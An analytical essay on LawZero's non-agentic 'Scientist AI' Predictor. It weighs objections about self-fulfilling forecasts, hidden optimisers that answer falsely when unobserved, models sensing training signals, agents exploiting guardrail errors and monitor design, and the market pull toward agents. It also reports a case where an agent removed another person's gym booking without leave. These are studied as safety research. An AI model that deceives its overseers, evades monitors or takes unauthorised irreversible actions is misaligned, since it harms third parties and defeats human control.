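LawZero explains that even a system whose only goal is accuracy might influence events to make its predictions come true. A footballer who plays for Brazil, for example, can forecast that Brazil will lose and then play badly to make sure of it. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed asking the AI about a hypothetical world in which its answer has no effect, for instance because someone deletes it unread. Critics on the forum LessWrong objected that this would make the predictions worse. People ask for forecasts in order to act on them, and a forecast for a world where nobody reads it may be wrong for a world where someone does.

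The 2026 version answers this objection by treating the release of a prediction as an event with its own effects. The Predictor estimates what would happen after each possible release, and the surrounding program looks for a forecast that would still be accurate once people had seen it. Suppose a bank has a 2 per cent chance of failing if the published forecast is low, and a 90 per cent chance if a high forecast frightens its customers. Both 2 and 90 per cent are then accurate forecasts. The program chooses between them by a written rule, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm. This choice still influences what happens, but people can inspect the rule, and the Predictor has no part in the choice.

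Sometimes no forecast would be accurate once published. If drivers avoid a motorway whenever the published chance of a jam is above 50 per cent, such a forecast might cut the chance to 10 per cent, while a forecast of 50 per cent or less might leave it at 80 per cent. The program would release the closest value it could find, here 50 per cent, which is still 30 points too low. The method also requires the Predictor to be right about what would happen if it released forecasts that are never in fact released, and Fornasiere and colleagues call this "an open problem".

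The LessWrong critics also doubted the 2025 claim that the system would have no awareness of its own situation. They argued that a strong predictor learns about whatever affects its data, which eventually includes the predictor itself. The new design largely incorporates this point, since the Predictor has to model the effects of its own answers. Its safety now depends on the Predictor having no preference about those effects, however well it models them. This position is more believable, but it relies more heavily on the claim that training will not produce a hidden goal.

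### Hidden optimisers and hidden knowledge

Training might produce a network that contains a hidden optimiser, a planning process with a goal that nobody chose. The network could predict accurately during training and later give false answers when they would serve that goal. One reader of *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* doubted this, because developers fit a model to past observations rather than trapping a finished planner in a box and telling it to predict. Someone else replied that the model that best predicts the data is likely to plan towards goals, because planning is more general than a collection of rules of thumb. The first reader is right about how training works, but that doesn't settle whether the resulting model will plan towards goals.

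The 2025 paper argued in reply that favouring simpler theories makes hidden agendas less likely. Each extra bit in a theory halves its prior probability, so adding ten bits of instructions for an agent would divide it by 1,024. Planning would also use computing power that the network needs for prediction. However, the length penalty applies most clearly to the theories, and a hidden optimiser could still arise in the network that approximates them.

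In 2026 Bengio and colleagues gave a reply that applies wherever the optimiser comes from. To do serious harm, the optimiser would have to produce a coordinated set of false harm estimates, and the safety bound covers any Predictor that does so. Training must also include questions about harm, so false answers would add to the training error. But an optimiser that gave false answers to only a few rare questions would add very little error. And if accurate prediction favours networks that plan, and planning tends to bring goals, dangerous Predictors could be common in the most accurate bands, which would make R_shell large. The problem remains open, though the 2026 version states it more precisely.

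A related difficulty is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model's answers to reflect what it internally represents. A network might represent that a bridge cable has corroded but still answer that the cable is sound, because inspectors usually write that. The Predictor's design helps because users can ask whether the cable is sound, not just what an inspector would say. The Explainer also gives its reasons in ordinary language, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each. Training penalises reasons that don't fit together or don't support the conclusion.

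This works only if "the cable is sound" comes to mean that the cable is sound, rather than that trustworthy people would say so. The paper expects the network to learn the intended meaning because a single fact about the cable explains measurements, reports and later accidents. It treats this as an assumption for researchers to test, and acknowledges that the problem "is not fully resolved" because a network could represent things that never appear in its verbal explanations. The paper argues that its safety bound does not need a full solution, which is correct as long as the bound is small.

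### What LawZero has tested

LawZero has published a design and a safety argument, but its pages report no results from a trained Predictor. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that the work was under way and that they would test each component at increasing scales. The July paper contains no experiments. It suggests checking whether a Predictor gives consistent answers across paraphrases and translations, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X". It also suggests fine-tuning an existing language model on rewritten data as a trial, although the full Predictor would not start from such a model.

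LawZero's research page describes experiments on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by switching parts of it off, as in the training technique dropout, or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered with perfect accuracy, and with examples in the prompt they could also learn to tell the two disturbances apart. Developers have used dropout during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use it as a sign that it is being trained. A hidden optimiser that behaved well only during training would need a sign of this kind.

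## Do competition and the search for capability turn tools into agents?

Even if LawZero can train a Predictor that has no goals, a company selling one may lose its customers to a company selling an agent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern gave two reasons to expect this: agents can do work that tools only advise on, and the freedom to act makes them more intelligent.

### The cost of waiting for a person

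The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one step of a process helps only in proportion to the time that step takes. Suppose an AI needs ten minutes to prepare a decision and a person needs ten minutes to review it. Even an infinitely fast AI would only cut the total from twenty minutes to ten, at most doubling the pace. Gwern's example is a high-frequency trading program whose human overseer accounts for half of the delay. It could never run more than twice as fast as it does now, which would put it at a severe disadvantage against rivals with no overseer.

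The pressure to drop the reviewer grows as the AI improves. At first, dropping the reviewer doubles the pace. Once the AI needs only one minute, the process takes eleven minutes with a reviewer and one without, so dropping the reviewer makes it eleven times as fast.

The human reviewer may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves the program suggested. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human errors increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick. This weakens the case for tools as a safety measure, because human review adds little protection when the reviewer can no longer judge the plan.

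Customers also usually want a result rather than advice, as when someone asks for directions in order to get somewhere. Gwern expects buyers to choose agents unless agents are considerably worse, though he accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop their adoption.

But Amdahl's law also implies that tools could remain competitive where human decisions take up little of the total time. If a drug trial takes three years and doctors spend a week deciding whether to run it, removing the doctors would save less than 1 per cent of the time. The argument for agents is much stronger in trading and software, where the other steps may take seconds. AI research is largely software work, and Bengio's most urgent request to the companies is not to let untrusted AI design its successors.

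### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Gwern's second, less obvious argument is that a system that chooses what to learn from can learn the same thing from far less data. Suppose engineers want to find the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a glue fails, to within a tenth of a degree. Testing every tenth of a degree takes about 1,000 tests. If they always test the middle of the remaining range, ten tests are enough, because each one halves the range and 2^10 is 1,024. Gwern cites a similar result for a simple learning problem, where the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

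Some useful data also won't exist until a system acts to produce it. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so the robot has to try its best guess and improve on it. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, which made it about as good as a professional. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it reached positions that never came up in the human games. Gwern adds that a tool can be unsafe because it lacks such experience. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their work contain little about what happens after one.

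Gwern also gives a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can behave as a tool by choosing to do nothing except communicate. Every strategy open to a tool is therefore open to an agent, so the agent's best strategy must score at least as well as the tool's. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that it looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. Otherwise it could search the larger set of strategies and settle on a worse one. The proof also allows a tie, and Gwern says a reader could accept it and still think tools and agents equally intelligent.

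This comparison is about performance, not safety. The larger set of strategies includes harmful ones, and one of those may score highest. An agent that can decline to act may still act when doing so would raise its score.

The second argument also defines actions broadly. Gwern includes a network's choice of which part of an image to examine, how long it computes, and the automatic search for good training settings. None of these has to involve a preference about the outside world, so a non-agentic system could use them all. Even the glue-testing procedure needs no preference about the temperature at which the glue fails. The argument still supports the narrower claim that some skills require trying things out in the world, and AlphaGo is good evidence for it.

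### Services and experiments

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future in which companies build many AI services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some would help develop others. Together, the services could match the abilities of a general agent without any one system pursuing long-term goals across all of them. Gwern summarises the report as a prediction that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

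Drexler's picture is a good answer to the idea that customers need a single, all-purpose agent. A system can translate a document, for example, without having any long-term plans. But a customer who wants a whole business run will pay for a system that coordinates the services, and that coordinator could well be an agent.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Bengio replied to the argument about intelligence by separating two tasks, making the best prediction from the available data and choosing which data to collect next. A good predictor can help with the second task by estimating an experiment's information gain, which is how much the result would reduce uncertainty on average.

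In the collapsed fishery example, the probability is 0.7 that overfishing is to blame and 0.3 that warmer water is. This amounts to 0.88 bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose that closing one bay to boats for a year would bring back its fish with probability 0.8 if overfishing is the cause and 0.1 if warmer water is. The expected information gain from closing the bay is then about 0.33 bits. If fishermen would report a bad season with probability 0.9 under overfishing and 0.8 under warmer water, the expected gain from asking them is only about 0.01 bits. The Predictor could recommend closing the bay, and people could decide whether to do it.

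Having a person approve each experiment works well when an experiment takes a year, but that person becomes the bottleneck when a researcher wants to run thousands of software experiments that take a second each. Bengio accepts that a system that ran its own experiments would be an agent, and he would put it behind a guardrail.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also asked whether a system trained to predict would be hopeless at practical tasks such as using a web page. Bengio replied that it could learn which actions tend to achieve which goals from records of what other agents did and what happened next, without reinforcement learning. But somebody has to build and run those other agents. A system meant to surpass them would also need to know about actions they never tried, as AlphaGo did.

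Bengio even expects Scientist AI to be more capable than current models of the same size, because it would reason in explicit steps and learn causal relationships that still hold when circumstances change. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably invest in a method that gave them better models. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that companies are too focused on competing to give a different method much attention. Both explanations are reasonable, but neither is evidence that the method works better.

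### What has happened since 2012

The chatbots that became popular in 2022 and 2023 seemed to fit Karnofsky's prediction that general AI would take the form of tools, because they answered questions and left any action to the user. But developers were already building scaffolds around them by 2023, and companies have since trained models specifically to act. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, describe a move from chatbots that answer one step at a time to agents that receive a goal and work out how to achieve it.

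The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often an agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent, while its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21 per cent.

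These results support Gwern's economic argument. They provide less evidence about intelligence, because the index does not compare agents with people who use an equally good tool. They also fit part of Drexler's picture, since each project has a limited scope and an end. But a single general model now does many kinds of project, which would be unexpected if narrow services were outcompeting general systems.

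The change also has drawbacks. Lu and Bengio recount a case reported by ABC News in which an Australian, fourth on the waiting list for a gym class, asked his agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue. The user told it to undo this, but it couldn't restore the reservation. A tool could have reported the same flaw without removing anyone.

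### Mathematics from single prompts

Mathematics provides the best recent evidence for tools. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, usually with one prompt per problem. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

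This is close to what Karnofsky had in mind. A person asks a question, the system works out an answer, and nothing else in the world has to change. Checkable code also removes much of the delay Gwern worried about, because a computer can check a proof faster than a person can. So an AI can do research at a very high level without acting as an agent in the world. But most other fields have no such checker. No program can confirm that a marketing plan will work, so someone has to try it.

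How people use a model is also weak evidence of how a company trained it. OpenAI has not released this model, and may have trained it with a great deal of reinforcement learning even if it then worked from a single prompt. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio explains that developers of the most advanced models use reinforcement learning to reward chains of reasoning that reach correct answers, actions that complete tasks, and behaviour that human raters approve of. It would be surprising if OpenAI had not used the first kind of reward to train a model that proves theorems.

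The mathematics results are therefore evidence that a system can be useful without acting in the world, but not that it can become capable without trial and error. A system can also act in the world without having learned by trial and error, as when someone puts a scaffold around a model trained only to predict text.

Rewarding valid proofs doesn't teach a model to flatter people, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how anyone reacts to it. The model could still learn to exploit a flaw in the checker. Bengio once showed a group of reinforcement learning researchers a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil", but his stated objection is to training an AI to achieve something in the world. Training on proofs is a milder case, provided the same model doesn't also get the other two kinds of training.

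### Building an agent on the Predictor

Bengio's position has moved towards agents. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in April 2026, he said he had focused his presentations on predictors without goals, while "what the world is demanding and building are these agents". He now wants to use the Predictor first as a guardrail for existing agents, and later as the basis for a new kind of agent. Wiblin says this answers what had been the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI, that the world wants agents and Scientist AI isn't one.

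In the basic method, a scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. It then carries out the action most likely to succeed among those with an acceptable risk. In Lu and Bengio's example of a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the chances that the patch repairs a vulnerability, interrupts an essential service or creates a new weakness. If one patch has a 95 per cent chance of working and a 6 per cent chance of interrupting the service, and another has chances of 90 and 1 per cent, a scaffold with a risk limit of 2 per cent would choose the second.

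Searching for the best action can select for the Predictor's errors in a way that answering single questions does not. Suppose the Predictor badly underestimates the harm of one action in 10,000. A scaffold that considers a million actions will encounter about 100 such actions. If some of them are also unusually effective, the scaffold will tend to pick them, even though neither it nor the Predictor has the goal of causing harm.

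Bengio warns that a clever agent trained separately from its guardrail could learn to find the guardrail's mistakes, much as people find prompts that get round a chatbot's safety training. He would instead train one network both to propose actions and to estimate their harm, and avoid optimising the proposals where the harm estimates are uncertain. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, so the system could reject an action when it has no reliable estimate. He believes the mathematics behind the Predictor can give the agent the same kind of guarantee, that its chance of achieving a harmful goal is extremely small if the goal is hard to achieve.

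But the formal work does not yet go that far. In their July 2026 paper, published three months after the interview, Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built on the Predictor out of scope, saying only that their guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor in such a system. The omission matters because the safety bound relies on a training process that never rewards consequences, whereas an agent has to choose actions for their consequences. Bengio would need a further argument to show that an agent choosing this way would not seek out the Predictor's errors. His plan for joint training, which is still a proposal, might supply one.

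Lu and Bengio take a more cautious approach in September 2026. They put the agency in the scaffold, keep the Predictor as a supervisor without goals, and surround both with other controls, such as limited permissions and independent checks. They also suggest a monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel and never queries or interferes with the agent, because a capable agent that detected the monitoring might change its behaviour. This approach is easier to defend than a guarantee for the whole agent, but it gives up the original appeal of non-agentic AI, that no part of the system would pursue goals.

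### Money and time

Wiblin's summary also reports the critics' view that frontier AI is advancing so fast, and costs so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. This objection is serious because LawZero has far less money than the leading companies. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that LawZero had raised more than US$35 million by August 2025. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to CAD $300 million. Wiblin puts the leading companies' combined spending at hundreds of billions of dollars, roughly a thousand times as much.

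Bengio said in April that a sum in the hundreds of millions would be enough for a proof of concept, while training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions. He expects Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model of the same size, because it can use the same kinds of network and the same raw data. A company that used a full-sized Scientist AI to monitor its agent would still need to train two models, roughly doubling the computing cost. A smaller guardrail might be enough, since it only has to predict harm, but Bengio agreed that a much more intelligent agent could outwit it.

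LawZero therefore plans two cheaper demonstrations. It would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It would also fine-tune a larger existing model and measure whether deception falls as training continues, although the mathematical guarantee does not apply to a model trained this way.

LawZero may have difficulty showing that honesty does not reduce a model's capability. In its early experiments, most openly available models scored worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning, whatever the training data. Bengio suspects that the developers had trained these models too closely to the tests. If so, lower scores after Scientist AI training would not show that the method had made the model less capable, and LawZero will need other tests to measure its effect.

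According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen fast, so agents may be much stronger by the time those products are ready. This is a bigger problem for the plan to replace agents than for the guardrail, because a company could add a guardrail to agents it already runs, while a late competitor would have to win over customers who already rely on agents.

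### Changing the incentives

If the market favours agents, governments could change the incentives. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) against building AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He prefers tools that lack at least one of the three. His proposals include legal limits on the computing power developers may use, and strict liability for the most dangerous systems, which would make developers pay for harm even without proof of negligence.

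In a September 2026 post, Bengio blamed the misbehaviour of recent agents on how companies train them, and said that effective governance and a different training framework can correct it. Later that month, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he called for governments to license frontier AI, as they do medicine and aviation, and to require liability insurance. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and deploy. He rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, and called the race "the product of choices".

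These measures would make companies bear more of the cost of unsafe agents without banning agents, and would give an advantage to designs with a good safety argument. Liability has this effect only for harms that a company or its insurer could pay for without going bankrupt, so preventing the worst outcomes would still depend on the licensing.

Limits on computing power are comparatively easy to enforce, because inspectors can count chips and data centres. But they restrict a large Predictor as much as a large agent. A rule that favoured non-agentic AI would have to identify agents. A company could pass an inspection with a model that only answers questions, which its customers then turn into an agent with a few lines of code, so the rule would have to cover this added code, or scaffold, as well as the model. Inspectors would also need access to training records, since they can't easily tell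 from a model's behaviour whether training rewarded it for the consequences of its outputs.

A single country that imposed such rules might fear falling behind the others. Bengio therefore proposes a treaty, starting with a group of democracies, whose members would develop AI safely, not use it to dominate others, and share its benefits. They would need ways to verify compliance. Wiblin objected that such a coalition could itself oppress the rest of the world, or fall under the control of one member. Bengio replied that power spread over ten governments is harder to abuse than power held by one, and that the group should eventually include every country.

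He also thinks regulation would be much easier if a safe and competitive AI already existed, because governments would no longer have to choose between safety and staying competitive.
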